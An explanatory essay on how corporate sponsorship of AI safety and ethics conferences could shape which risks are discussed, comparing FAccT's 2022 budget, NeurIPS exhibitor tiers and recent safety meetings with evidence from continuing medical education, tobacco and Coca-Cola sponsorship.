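# How industry sponsorship of safety conferences shapes which AI risks get discussed

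## Sponsors, safety conferences and the comparison with medicine

An AI safety conference is a meeting whose main subject is harm from artificial intelligence and how to prevent it. Several kinds of meeting fit this definition. At alignment workshops, researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, hosted the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* in March of that year for more than 200 people, including policymakers, with sessions on evaluating AI systems, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and governance. AI ethics conferences deal more with discrimination, accountability and the effects of algorithms on particular communities. One of the best known, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), met in Montréal in June 2026 and draws scholars from computer science, law, the social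 sciences and the humanities, according to the UT Austin School of Information (2026). Noeon Research's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* covered policy as well as technical work, with talks on regulating the most advanced models and on cooperation between China and the West. Governments also hold a series of AI summits, which Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

AI companies help fund some of these meetings, and their own products cause many of the harms discussed there. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) found that Google sponsored FAccT in each of its first three years. Organisers who depend on such money may give more room to the risks a sponsor is comfortable hearing about, and less to others. Direct evidence of this is scarce. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) recorded 19,124 sponsorships at 168 leading conferences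 between 2000 and 2024, and notes that there is little research on how industry involvement affects such meetings. Most earlier work comes from medicine and public health.

The programme deserves attention because conference slots are limited and someone has to ration them. FAccT (2026) received a record 985 full papers, up from 812. A place on the programme also has measurable value. In 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting, so a large set of papers was never presented there. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2020) used the cancellation as a natural experiment on 29,142 papers. Presenting a paper at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who usually post their papers online well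 before a conference. However, an official or funder who reads few papers may depend on the programme more than a political scientist does.

### The terms

Sponsorship means money, services or paid staff time that an organisation gives a conference, usually in return for listed benefits. The benefits in FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* include a logo on the website, free places and, for larger sponsors, access to a database of attendees who have opted in. Noeon Research tells registrants that it may share their names, affiliations and email addresses with sponsors unless they opt out. The sponsorship share is the part of a conference's costs that sponsors cover.

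Three safeguards recur in this field, and FAccT has adopted a version of each. Disclosure means publishing who paid, how much and for what. A firewall is a rule that stops sponsors from choosing topics, speakers or content. A general fund pools all sponsors' money so that no sponsor can earmark its contribution for a particular session.

A risk framing is a choice of which harm counts as the problem, who causes it and what kind of remedy fits. Topic bias means that a programme covers some subjects more and others less than it would have without the sponsor. Slant is one-sided treatment of a subject on the programme. Perceived bias is the share of attendees who say they noticed commercial bias.

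Suppose the maker of a blood-pressure drug pays for a course on high blood pressure. If the organisers would otherwise have included a session on diet and now leave it out, that is topic bias. If the lecturers cover every drug in the class but dwell on the good effects of the sponsor's and the bad effects of its rivals', that is slant, and Bowman (1986), in *The Impact of Drug Company Funding*, found something close to it in two real courses with different funders. Perceived bias is whatever the doctors report on the evaluation form afterwards, and it can be low when a good deal is missing, since few people notice a session that never took place. Katz and colleagues, in *Academia-industry collaboration in continuing medical education* (2002), compared company-funded symposia with an independently planned course. The symposia covered a much narrower range of topics, yet attendees rated both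 highly. (A high rating for quality is not quite a finding of no perceived bias, but it suggests that the audience did not feel short-changed.)

Google researchers organised a workshop on federated learning, a way of training a model on data that stays on people's own devices. Abdalla and Abdalla distinguish two meanings of privacy, keeping data from adversaries and privacy as a human right, and they judged that the workshop dwelt on the first. This is a risk framing, because better engineering is the remedy if the threat is an outsider who steals data, whereas treating privacy as a right calls the company's own data collection into question and may require a law. The workshop's emphasis would be topic bias if it would have spent more time on rights without Google, but nobody knows whether it would have, because Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable workshop without Google. Slant would be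 a different problem, such as talks that praised federated learning and skipped the known attacks on it. An audience of engineers who had come for the engineering might well have reported no bias of any kind.

### Why medicine

Doctors take continuing medical education (CME) courses to keep their knowledge and licences current. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) reported that all but six US states required some CME for doctors renewing a licence. The national Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) accredits the organisations that run the courses. ACCME (2026) counted 242,511 courses and other activities in 2025.

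Drug and device companies have long paid for a large part of continuing medical education. Fletcher (2008), in *Pharma and CME*, put their contribution at about 60 per cent of course income in 2006. Company money given towards the cost of a course, called commercial support, came to about $842 million in 2025, or 22 per cent of income, according to ACCME. Advertising and exhibition fees brought in another 22 per cent. Only some totals include those fees, so the companies' apparent share can double depending on which total is used.

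The resemblance to AI safety conferences is fairly close. Doctors have duties to their patients, much as officials and safety researchers have duties to people whom AI might harm. In both cases, the sponsor sells a product that the audience is supposed to judge, and its money makes the meeting cheaper for that audience. Fletcher objected that people who teach on company-supported courses are in effect paid by the makers of the products they teach about. Many academics who work on AI ethics are in a similar position. Abdalla and Abdalla examined computer science faculty at four leading universities who had published on ethics or fairness. Of the 33 whose funding they could establish, 19 had received money directly from a large technology company. They could not establish the funding of another 16.

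Abdalla and Abdalla prefer to compare technology companies with tobacco companies. They concede that the analogy is "both polarizing and imperfect", because most people think technology has done more good than harm, and because it is much easier to show that smoking has killed someone than to show what an algorithm has done to a democracy. They kept it partly because colleagues who saw no problem with company funding began to see one once tobacco came up. The analogy is a poor basis for estimating the size of an effect, though it may help to get a hearing. Drug companies are a better match because they make useful things and their scientists have knowledge that audiences have reason to want. The Institute of Medicine committee accepted that an industry scientist in a seminar on drug development can have real educational value. Conference organisers have the same reason to want engineers from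 AI companies on the programme.

Medicine also has decades of rules on commercial support to learn from. ACCME issued guidelines in 1987, standards in 1992 and stricter standards in 2004. Although medicine is the best-studied case available, the committee found little systematic research on whether company support biases individual courses or the overall range of courses offered.

### Where the comparison is weak

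A drug company wants doctors to prescribe its drug, and prescriptions can be counted. Bowman and Pearle (1988), in *Changes in Drug Prescribing Patterns Related to Commercial Company Funding*, asked doctors what they prescribed just before a course and again six months later, for three courses each funded mostly by a single company. The doctors reported their own prescribing and many did not reply, so the data had obvious faults, but prescribing was a clear outcome to measure. There is no comparable record of which risks attendees took more seriously in the six months after an AI summit.

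It is also hard to say what an AI company wants an audience to believe. It might gain from attention to a risk that its own product handles well, or from rules that burden smaller rivals more, but it might lose from either if the resulting regulation were strict enough. Some of its staff may simply be frightened of what they are building. Anyone who alleges bias therefore has to say beforehand which risks the sponsor wants discussed more, and why. Otherwise almost any programme can seem to suit the sponsor, and the allegation doesn't explain why a programme covers some risks and not others.

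Continuing medical education is also more closely regulated than AI conferences. Doctors need continuing education credits, and the accreditor, ACCME, can put course providers on probation. AI conferences have no common accreditor, and attendees don't need a licence. FAccT (2023) reviewed sponsorship rules at other conferences and could not find a policy at the International Conference on Machine Learning, the main conference on human-computer interaction or the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Medical findings from after 1992 come from a system with standards for commercial support, so sponsors could have more influence at an unregulated AI conference than those findings suggest.

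Sponsors have less opportunity to influence selection at FAccT than at many CME sessions. Many CME sessions are lectures by invited speakers, whereas FAccT chooses its papers by peer review in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Abdalla and Abdalla reply that public health and the life sciences also have peer review and never regarded it as a cure for conflicts of interest. They are right, though peer review still makes it difficult for a sponsor to pick individual papers. It does not limit a sponsor's influence over the choice of keynote speakers or over which papers people write and submit.

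Finally, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) stresses that technology companies generate and control much of the data that outsiders need to study their products. Medical studies cannot capture this difference at all. A researcher who depends on a company for access has reason to stay on good terms with it even if it never sponsors a conference. On this point the medical comparison probably understates the influence of AI companies, and counting sponsorship money will miss this influence.

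### The chain from money to policy

The worry about sponsorship is right only if four things are true: company money reaches the conference, the money gives the company influence over the programme, that influence changes which risks people discuss there, and the changed discussion alters what researchers study or what governments do. Each of these needs its own evidence, because proving one does little to establish the next.

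Whether money arrives is the easiest to check, since most sponsors want their logos seen.

Sponsors can influence the programme openly or tacitly. EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms, lists the chance to ["identify or propose topics"](#) that will shape new technologies as one reason to sponsor its 2026 meeting.

EAAMO offers sponsors a voice that FAccT expressly denies them, although proposing a topic falls short of choosing it. Tacit influence is harder to rule out, because a firewall can stop a sponsor from picking speakers but can't stop an organiser from thinking about next year's budget. Critics told the Institute of Medicine committee that course organisers may understand, without being told, that a company will give no more money if they leave out the topics and speakers it likes. Sometimes a sponsor makes the point openly. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that Imperial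 Tobacco withheld its usual funding from an annual law conference at the University of Toronto after law students helped to bring charges against a shop that had sold tobacco to a minor.

To show that company influence changed which risks were discussed, one has to know what the programme would have looked like without it. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop* of December 2025 illustrates the difficulty. Four of its six featured speakers worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, as did one of the five members of its programme committee, who worked at Anthropic. The talk titles focus heavily on interpretability, testing and the security of AI agents; one mentions democracy and none mentions jobs. Because this was an alignment workshop, its organisers might have chosen much the same talks without any company involvement, though someone who worries mainly about unemployment might see topic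 bias in the list.

Two explanations other than sponsorship could account for a programme that favours the industry's view. Wang observes that companies tend to sponsor conferences whose topics already match their interests, so a match between sponsor and programme may only reflect the company's choice of conference. The bias may also begin long before the conference. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which companies fund researchers whose outlook already suits them and then leave them alone. Those researchers publish more and advance in their careers, and organisers eventually invite them in good faith. The programme would then favour the industry's view even if the conference took no industry money, so rules about sponsorship would not correct the bias.

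The step from discussion to research or policy has the least evidence. The hurricane study concerns individual papers and citations, and a paper can gain readers without its subject gaining funding or new laws. There is still some reason to expect an effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that policy on a harm usually begins with somebody noticing it and drawing attention to it. A conference is one place where that happens. But officials also read newspapers, meet lobbyists and answer to voters, so anyone tracing a policy change to a conference would need to show that these other influences had not already caused it.

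## Finding out who pays and what they receive

Whether a sponsor could influence a programme depends partly on how badly the organisers need its money. To find out, take these steps:

1. List every sponsor and the amount it gave, and put subsidiaries under the company that owns them.
2. List the benefits that each level of sponsorship buys.
3. Divide total sponsorship by the conference's total costs to get the sponsorship share. Then work out the largest sponsor's share, both of the sponsorship and of the costs.
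4. Look for help that does not appear on the sponsor page, such as free services, staff time, separately funded side events and grants that pass through non-profits.

### Sponsors and amounts

Sponsors' names are usually easy to find, but it is harder to find out how much they gave. In 2022, Klaudia Jaźwińska went through the websites of the top 25 computer science conferences, covering 2019 to 2021, for *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Some conferences published only a list of supporters. Others sorted them into levels such as "Platinum" or "Diamond", but the price of a level varied by conference and year, and one level could cover a wide range. For example, a Platinum sponsor of SIGMOD/PODS, a database conference, might have given between $16,000 and $31,999 in 2021. When a level covers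 such a wide range, it is best to do the calculation twice, once with the lowest amount and once with the highest.

Jaźwińska found that the ten most frequent sponsors included Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company. The only non-industry supporter among the most frequent and most generous was the US National Science Foundation, which typically gave between $15,000 and $25,000.

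DeepMind's sponsorship also shows why it matters who owns a sponsor. FAccT's steering committee voted to turn Google down as a sponsor of the 2022 meeting, but DeepMind, which has the same owner, gave the meeting $75,000. Anyone who treats the two companies as unrelated will wrongly conclude that FAccT took no money from Google's owner that year.

Wang covered many more conferences over a longer period, searching by hand the websites and printed proceedings of 2,670 meetings held between 2000 and 2024. The meetings belonged to 172 conferences in the top two grades of ICORE, a ranking run by computer science societies. All but four of the conferences had a company sponsor at some point, and 3,474 companies appear in the data. The proportion of conferences with company sponsors rose from under half to over 70 per cent between 2005 and 2009. The number of different sponsors nearly doubled from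 2015 to 2019, and CVPR, a computer vision conference, had more than 100 in 2017. Sponsorship dipped between 2020 and 2024, perhaps because the pandemic moved meetings online, where sponsors get less attention.

Fewer than a fifth of the companies accounted for 80 per cent of these sponsorships. Wang measured the concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every company sponsors equally often and approaches 1 if a single company does nearly all the sponsoring. The coefficient was 0.76 for companies and 0.49 for conferences, so sponsorships are spread more evenly among the conferences than among the companies.

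Wang counted sponsorships, not dollars, and left out non-profits and companies that only rented an exhibition stand. Applied to FAccT 2022, this method would count seven company sponsors equally, although Amazon gave fifteen times as much as Microsoft, and would miss $105,000 from three foundations. The data are useful for identifying companies that sponsor many conferences, but they can't show how much any one conference depends on its sponsors.

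### What each level buys

At the 2021 meeting of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, a "Hero Sponsor" paid at least $50,000 and received 34 benefits, by Jaźwińska's count. Across the 25 conferences, the top sponsors' benefits included free registrations, private meeting rooms, press support, statistics on attendees, databases of people interested in a job, and the chance to fund prizes or student grants.

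Much of this sponsorship is for recruitment. A commenter who signed as "Less Cynical" replied to Jaźwińska that companies sponsor conferences to hire attendees, and that students find this useful because most computer science PhDs do not get academic posts. The commenter added that companies spend far more on employing researchers than on sponsoring conferences.

The sponsors of NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, fit that explanation fairly well. NeurIPS is a general machine learning conference, though FAR.AI held its San Diego Alignment Workshop immediately before the 2025 meeting. According to NeurIPS, that meeting drew about 24,500 people to San Diego. NeurIPS calls its sponsors exhibitors and listed at least 27 at the Diamond level in 2025. At least seven of these were trading firms, such as Jane Street and Citadel, which want to hire people who are good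 at machine learning and have no obvious stake in which AI risks get discussed. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were also Diamond exhibitors, and they do have a stake, so the two groups' payments are worth adding up separately.

NeurIPS's published prices for 2024 exhibitors ranged from $12,000 for Bronze to $90,000 for Diamond. At that price, 27 Diamond exhibitors would have paid a total of $2.43 million. All five main levels included a logo on the website, free registrations (two for Bronze, sixteen for Diamond) and access to a database of attendees who were open to recruiters. Only Platinum, at $50,000, and Diamond exhibitors could apply to give a talk, panel, workshop or demonstration at the Expo, a section of the conference devoted to work in industry. Gold cost $35,000, so exhibitors had to pay at least $15,000 more than that to be able to apply.

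The right to apply does not guarantee a slot. For 2026, NeurIPS again let only Platinum and Diamond exhibitors apply to the Expo, which excludes companies that pay less. Each exhibitor may submit up to three applications, and an Expo team chooses among them and rejects pure sales pitches. On any list of benefits, the ones to note are those that give a sponsor time in front of the audience. A small meeting may do this informally. The *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025*, held in Tokyo with 120 seats, put its sponsors in the opening session with the welcome and the first talk. By contrast, the extra benefit that FAccT reserved for its top level, at $75,000, was signage during one meal.

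### The FAccT 2022 budget

FAccT used to disclose its sponsors and what each sponsorship level bought, but not how much each sponsor gave. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) published the 2022 amounts in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, so readers can examine that year's whole budget.

Ten sponsors gave $365,000. DeepMind, Amazon, Sony AI and the foundation Luminate each gave $75,000, or 20.5 per cent of the total. The Sloan Foundation gave $20,000. The MacArthur Foundation, Naver, LG and Twitter each gave $10,000, and Microsoft gave $5,000. Companies gave $260,000 in all, or 71 per cent of the sponsorship.

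Sponsorship covered 46 per cent of the conference's $786,500 cost. Companies provided 71 per cent of the sponsorship money but covered 33 per cent of the total cost, so quoting only the first figure could suggest that they paid for most of the conference. Each of the four largest sponsors covered 9.5 per cent of the cost. Registration fees brought in $187,000, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the society behind the conference, added $223,000 from a special fund. The conference still ran a deficit of $11,500.

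The costs divide as follows, using Barocas and Hildebrandt's own description of what the conference could not do without.

| Item | Cost | Essential? |
|---|---|---|
| ACM fee | $110,000 | Yes |
| Venue hire | $96,500 | Yes |
| Event management and project support | $55,000 | Yes |
| Streaming | $40,000 | Yes |
| Online platform and transcription | $35,000 | Yes |
| *Essential items* | *$336,500* | |
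| Travel support and accessibility grants | $190,000 | No |
| Catering | $130,000 | No |
| Diversity scholars and community keynote | $80,000 | No |
| Invited speakers | $50,000 | No |
| *Other items* | *$450,000* | |
| Total | $786,500 | |

Barocas and Hildebrandt put the essential costs at $386,500, but the essential items they name add up to $50,000 less. They probably included invited speakers by mistake, since these also cost $50,000 and they class them as desirable but inessential.

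The correction makes FAccT look less dependent on sponsorship. Barocas and Hildebrandt calculated that without it the conference would have fallen nearly $200,000 short of its essential costs. The corrected shortfall is $149,500. Fee income would have had to rise by 80 per cent to cover that, whereas on their figure it would have had to more than double. If the companies had left but the three foundations had stayed, the shortfall would have been $44,500.

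All of these shortfalls exclude the ACM's $223,000. With that money, FAccT had $410,000 from sources other than sponsors in 2022, enough to pay for the essentials on either figure. But it was a one-time gift due to expire in 2023, so the 2022 total is a poor guide to later years. The ACM also keeps any surplus the conference makes and covers any loss, which gives the organisers some protection if a sponsor pulls out late.

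### Do fees cover the core costs?

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, objected that Jaźwińska's article gave no evidence of companies controlling research. He wrote that every conference he had been involved with covered its core costs from registration fees. Company money generally went on extras such as student travel grants, which organisers can shrink or drop. If that were true everywhere, losing a sponsor would not endanger a conference.

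FAccT did not meet this standard in 2022, when fees covered only 56 per cent of its essential costs. Dietterich was speaking of conferences he knew, so one exception doesn't refute him, but it does mean an organiser can't assume the rule holds without checking the budget. Barocas and Hildebrandt recommended that FAccT adopt much the same rule as a planning target, setting fees high enough to pay for the essentials and treating everything else as extra.

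FAccT spent $190,000 on travel support and accessibility grants, and without such help some students, people from civil society and scholars from poorer countries could not come. *Sponsorship Opportunities*, from the AI, Ethics, and Society conference (AIES), likewise says that sponsors' money keeps fees low and pays for student scholarships. If these attendees are the most likely to raise harms that companies would prefer to ignore, losing a sponsor could narrow the discussion even though the conference goes ahead. An organiser who cares about them may therefore feel some pressure to keep the sponsor happy.

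NeurIPS is in a much stronger position, mainly because it has savings. The foundation that runs it is a US non-profit, so its tax returns are public. According to ProPublica's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Inc*, it spent $7.97 million in the 2024 tax year and held $17.5 million in assets, about two years' spending. NeurIPS (2020) explained that it keeps enough in reserve to survive the total loss of a meeting, because it signs contracts with venues and hotels up to five years ahead. Those reserves would also cover the loss of a Diamond exhibitor.

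The foundation's tax returns do not show whether fees cover the core costs. Cause IQ, which compiles data on non-profits, lists $2.7 million in contributions and $6.6 million in income from the foundation's services for the year to May 2024. Exhibitors' payments could fall under either heading, so the sponsorship share is unknown. Civic Intelligence reports gross receipts of $15.2 million for the following year, but that figure can include the proceeds of selling investments, so it is not directly comparable with revenue.

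The Technical AI Safety Conference was free to attend in 2025 and 2026. So was the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), an invitation-only meeting in February 2025, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Because attendees paid no fees, someone else covered the whole cost of each meeting. The funder could have been a university, a foundation or the organisers, and not necessarily an AI company. But Dietterich's reassurance does not apply to free safety conferences, which may depend on one or two funders much more heavily than a large computer science conference does.

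### Money that the sponsor page leaves out

Microsoft gave FAccT the least money of any sponsor in 2022 but had the most people involved of any company. Barocas and Hildebrandt counted seven people with Microsoft ties among the 72 members of the steering committee, which votes on disputed sponsors. (Barocas works at Microsoft Research, and the review describes him as conflicted.) NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2026* lists fifteen officers and board members, of whom eight work for companies, four of them at Google Research or Google DeepMind. Some committee and board members may do this work in their own time out of loyalty to the field. Others may do it in hours their employer pays for, which do not normally appear in a conference budget. The simplest record would list the number of people each company has on each committee next to the amount it gave.

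Gifts of services are also easy to miss. AI Safety 東京 (AI Safety Tokyo) credited EA Japan with translation for the Technical AI Safety Conference in 2024. A free venue can be worth far more. FAccT paid $96,500 for its rooms and Wi-Fi in 2022, so the free loan of a comparable building would have been worth more than any single sponsor's gift. IASEAI met at the headquarters of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2025 and at UNESCO House in 2026. If it paid no rent, the OECD and UNESCO may have been among its main supporters.

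Labels can also mislead. The Technical AI Safety Conference of May 2026 declared one sponsor, MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It listed Noeon Research and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as partners. Noeon is an AI company, and *EU-Japan AI Bridge*, the programme of a meeting for researchers and start-ups, included its chief scientist in a session on Japan's frontier AI research start-ups. Noeon was a declared sponsor of the 2024 conference. In 2026 one Noeon employee, Blaine Rogers, moderated the panel on AI safety and another sat on it. Rogers is also on the membership list of AI Safety 東京. Noeon hid none of this, but a reader who looked only for the word "sponsor" would conclude that no AI company had supported the 2026 meeting.

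Side events often have separate funders. Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning* (2025) records a grant of $12,545 for a workshop on technical AI governance at that year's conference in Vancouver. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended the grant. The sum is small next to a NeurIPS package, but it went to a single workshop on a single subject, whereas a general fund spreads a sponsor's money over the whole conference. A grant like this may therefore bias the choice of topics more than its size suggests. Foundations, like companies, have preferences about risks, so their funding is worth tracing too.

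FAR.AI, which runs the Alignment Workshops, raises money for the organisation as a whole. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, with Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. The money is for research as well as events, so a reader would need a particular workshop's budget to know how much of the money went to that workshop. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) mentions a panel of leading funders of alignment research at FAR.AI's December 2025 meeting, so funders were on the programme, though they may not have paid for it.

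Barocas and Hildebrandt point out that many philanthropic foundations depend on money made in industry, that donors often keep a vote on the board, and that endowments may hold shares in the companies a conference is trying to avoid. Almost any grant in this field leads back to a technology company if traced far enough. It is reasonable to stop at the person or body that decides whether to provide the money again next year, because the organisers have reason to please them.

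### AI safety conferences in 2025 and 2026

Recent AI safety conferences publish much less about their sponsorship than FAccT did for 2022. The IASEAI conference has grown quickly, and Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026) reported more than 800 researchers from 65 countries at its second meeting. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) covers privacy, fairness and attacks on AI systems. Its *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* has a section for sponsors and supporters. One supporter, the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, also supplied a programme chair, according to its *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions*. In the table, "none found" means that a search turned up nothing. The organisers may still have published the information or be willing to provide it.

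| Conference | Funders named | Amounts or prices |
|---|---|---|
| IASEAI, Paris, 2025 and 2026 | None found | None found; the 2025 meeting was free |
| IEEE SaTML, Munich, March 2026 | BIFOLD | None found |
| FAR.AI Alignment Workshops, San Diego (December 2025) and London (March 2026) | None found for the workshops; foundations fund FAR.AI as a whole | Over $30 million committed to FAR.AI in 2025; no workshop budget found |
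| Technical AI Safety Conference, Oxford, May 2026 | MATS as sponsor; Noeon Research and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as partners | None found; attendance was free |
| NeurIPS, San Diego and Mexico City, 2025 | Exhibitors, by level | No amount per company; 2024 prices from $12,000 to $90,000; tax returns for the whole foundation |

NeurIPS, the only general conference in the table, has the most complete record, but even its sponsorship is becoming harder to trace. In April 2026, its page for that year's exhibitors had a heading for levels but no prices under it. There is too little information to calculate a sponsorship share for any of the conferences devoted to safety. Staff roles are easier to find. Besides the Anthropic employee on the programme committee of the *San Diego Alignment Workshop*, a Google DeepMind scientist was on the four-person committee of the *London Alignment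 Workshop*. These roles are worth recording, though they don't show that either employer paid for anything.

The table leaves out the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 because a government summit needs a different kind of search. Public money usually pays for part of a summit, so the host ministry's budget and tender notices matter as much as any list of sponsors. Companies may also pay for receptions and side events with money that never passes through the government's accounts.

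If a search finds nothing, the next step is to write to the organisers. The commenter "Less Cynical" expected academics who run conferences to be happy to explain how they use sponsors' money, and Barocas and Hildebrandt's review suggests that the figures exist and fit on a page or two. The useful questions are what the meeting cost, how much each funder gave in cash or services, and what the organisers would have cut if the largest funder had said no.

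## What company money did to medical and public health programmes

A budget shows how much a conference depends on a company, but not whether the company's money changed the programme. Researchers in medicine and public health have looked for such changes by comparing sessions that a company paid for directly with sessions it did not control, and by reading what sponsors and organisers wrote to each other. Most of their studies are small, several are more than thirty years old, and none assigned sponsors to conferences at random, so each study's methods matter.

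### The range of topics

Pri-Med was a series of conferences for primary care clinicians that Harvard Medical School developed with the firm M/C Communications. By the time Katz, Goldfinger and Fletcher evaluated it in *Academia-industry collaboration in continuing medical education*, 19 conferences had drawn more than 100,000 clinicians. For each conference, a faculty committee planned a three-day Harvard course, and drug companies separately funded a set of symposia.

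At four of the conferences, the Harvard course had 221 talks on 133 topics. The companies' 103 symposia covered 30 topics, most of them linked to products the funders had recently launched.

The raw figures exaggerate the gap, because a programme with twice as many talks has room for more topics. A fairer comparison estimates how many topics the Harvard course would have covered with only 103 talks, picked at random from the 221. A topic with one talk would have a 103/221 chance of remaining, or about 0.466. A topic with two talks would be lost only if neither talk was picked. The chance of that is 118/221 × 117/220, or about 0.284, so the topic would remain with a probability of about 0.716.

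The answer then depends on how the 221 talks were spread over the 133 topics. The totals leave room for anything between these two extremes:

| Spread of the 221 talks | Calculation | Topics expected in 103 talks |
|---|---|---|
| As even as possible: 88 topics with two talks, 45 with one | (88 × 0.716) + (45 × 0.466) | About 84 |
| As uneven as possible: 132 topics with one talk, one topic with 89 | (132 × 0.466) + 1 | About 62 |

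The figure is probably closer to 84, since a sensible committee would not give 89 talks to one subject. This correction reduces the ratio from more than four to one to between two and three to one.

Repetition could explain some of what remains. The companies held about 26 symposia at each of the four conferences. If they had repeated the same 26 each time, the roughly 103 symposia would have covered only about 26 topics, and a doctor who went to one conference might not have noticed that the range was narrow. The Harvard course may have repeated talks too, but it gave about 55 per conference and covered 133 topics, so it could not have given the same programme each time. Repetition does not explain why most of the companies' topics matched their new products.

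Nobody assigned topics to the course and the symposia at random. The faculty committee may have deliberately left new drugs to the companies. If so, the symposia were narrow partly because the course already covered so much. Katz, Goldfinger and Fletcher also had inside knowledge of the programme they were assessing, and they favoured the arrangement behind the Harvard course.

Companies funded that course too. Several paid M/C Communications, which passed the money to the medical school as an educational grant. Katz and colleagues therefore compared two ways of taking company money, and their result is weak evidence about conferences that take none. It is relevant mainly to sessions that a company pays for directly, and the nearest equivalent at NeurIPS is the Expo.

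A study with a truly unsponsored comparison group would be more useful, but such groups are hard to find in medicine. *Scientific Meetings in Medical Oncology* (Gebbia, Piazza and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 cancer meetings held in southern Italy between 2015 and 2025. Drug companies sponsored 96 of them, alone or with public institutions. The other three are too few to show what an unsponsored programme looks like.

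Nearly half of the Italian meetings dealt with a single theme, but sponsorship does not seem to be the reason. Companies were the only sponsors of similar shares of local and regional meetings (53 and 54 per cent), yet 61 per cent of local meetings had a single theme, against 21 per cent of regional ones. Local meetings were much smaller, with a median attendance of 25 against 72, and a small meeting has less room for variety whoever pays for it. Sponsorship may not explain the programme of a large congress on gum disease either. *Transparency and conflicts of interest disclosure at an international periodontology conference* reports 73 sessions on treatments and 19 on other subjects. Dental companies sponsored 30 of the 74 main lectures, but gum specialists would want to hear about treatments anyway.

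### Symposia on passive smoking

Tobacco companies had a more definite aim than most sponsors. By the mid-1980s, studies had linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer, and bans on smoking in public places threatened cigarette sales. Governments find it easier to act when scientists agree, so the companies had reason to keep them disagreeing. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero quotes notes from a 1988 industry meeting in London about a Philip Morris plan for teams of scientists around the world "to keep the controversy alive". Companies paid consultants to attend scientific meetings. Their law firms funded research on stress, diet and genetics, which offered other explanations for smokers' diseases.

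*Sponsored Symposia on Environmental Tobacco Smoke* (Bero, Galbraith and Rennie, 1994) compared 297 symposium articles on passive smoking with 100 articles on the same subject from scientific journals. Among the symposium articles, 46 per cent agreed with the tobacco industry's position, compared with 20 per cent of the journal articles. The symposium articles were also less likely to assess the effects of smoke on health (22 per cent, compared with 49 per cent in the journals). With samples of this size, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

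The difference in health coverage is the more useful result for anyone judging a conference programme. About one in five articles in the symposium volumes addressed the question of harm, compared with about one in two in the journals. An article that measures how much smoke is in an office can be accurate without addressing harm. A programme made up largely of such articles can play down a risk even if no speaker says anything false.

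The comparison is weakened because symposia and journals differ in more than their funding. Journals usually send articles to independent reviewers, who might have rejected some that favoured the industry. Symposia without industry support would have been a better control. Tobacco is also an extreme case, because the industry's own documents show that it intended to mislead, and it would be wrong to expect gaps this large from an ordinary sponsor.

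### Coca-Cola and the causes of obesity

Coca-Cola could accept that obesity was a problem and still benefit if people blamed it on a lack of exercise rather than on sugary drinks. An AI company that worries about some dangers and sells products connected with others could also prefer one framing of risk over another.

The evidence comes from emails that US Right to Know, a non-profit that investigates the food industry, obtained through freedom of information requests to public institutions in the United States and Britain between 2015 and 2018. It picked institutions whose researchers had acknowledged company funding or had a record of working with industry. In *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers*, Gunnarsson, Ruskin and colleagues (2023) went through the 11,488 pages and found 239 events, 158 of which Coca-Cola had funded in some way. The proportion means very little,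 because US Right to Know looked where it expected to find company money. Freedom of information requests also largely miss private universities. Ruskin works for the group and helped to screen the documents, but the article quotes the emails at length, so readers can check most of its interpretations.

| Subject of the event | Events that Coca-Cola funded |
|---|---|
| Obesity in general | 38 |
| Physical activity | 34 |
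| Nutrition | 21 |
| Collaboration between academics and companies | 12 |
| Sweeteners | 9 |
| Paediatrics | 6 |
| Coca-Cola itself | 5 |
| Diabetes | 3 |
| A tax on soda | 1 |
| Outside these categories | 29 |

Coca-Cola sponsored 34 events on physical activity and one on a soda tax. That one was probably a private forum in Bogotá in 2014, which the staff who sent the invitations described as being about the harms of such a tax. This is what one would expect from a company that preferred to talk about exercise. However, a congress on physical activity discusses physical activity whether or not Coca-Cola pays, so the sponsorship may only have given some meetings more money to spend. Showing topic bias requires looking at what was on the programmes of particular meetings.

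In 2015 Coca-Cola paid $30,000 to be keynote sponsor of the National Physical Activity Plan Congress, which let it choose a keynote speaker. FAccT's four largest sponsors in 2022 each paid two and a half times as much and got no say over speakers. How much a sponsor pays is evidently a poor guide to its influence, which depends on what the organisers are willing to sell.

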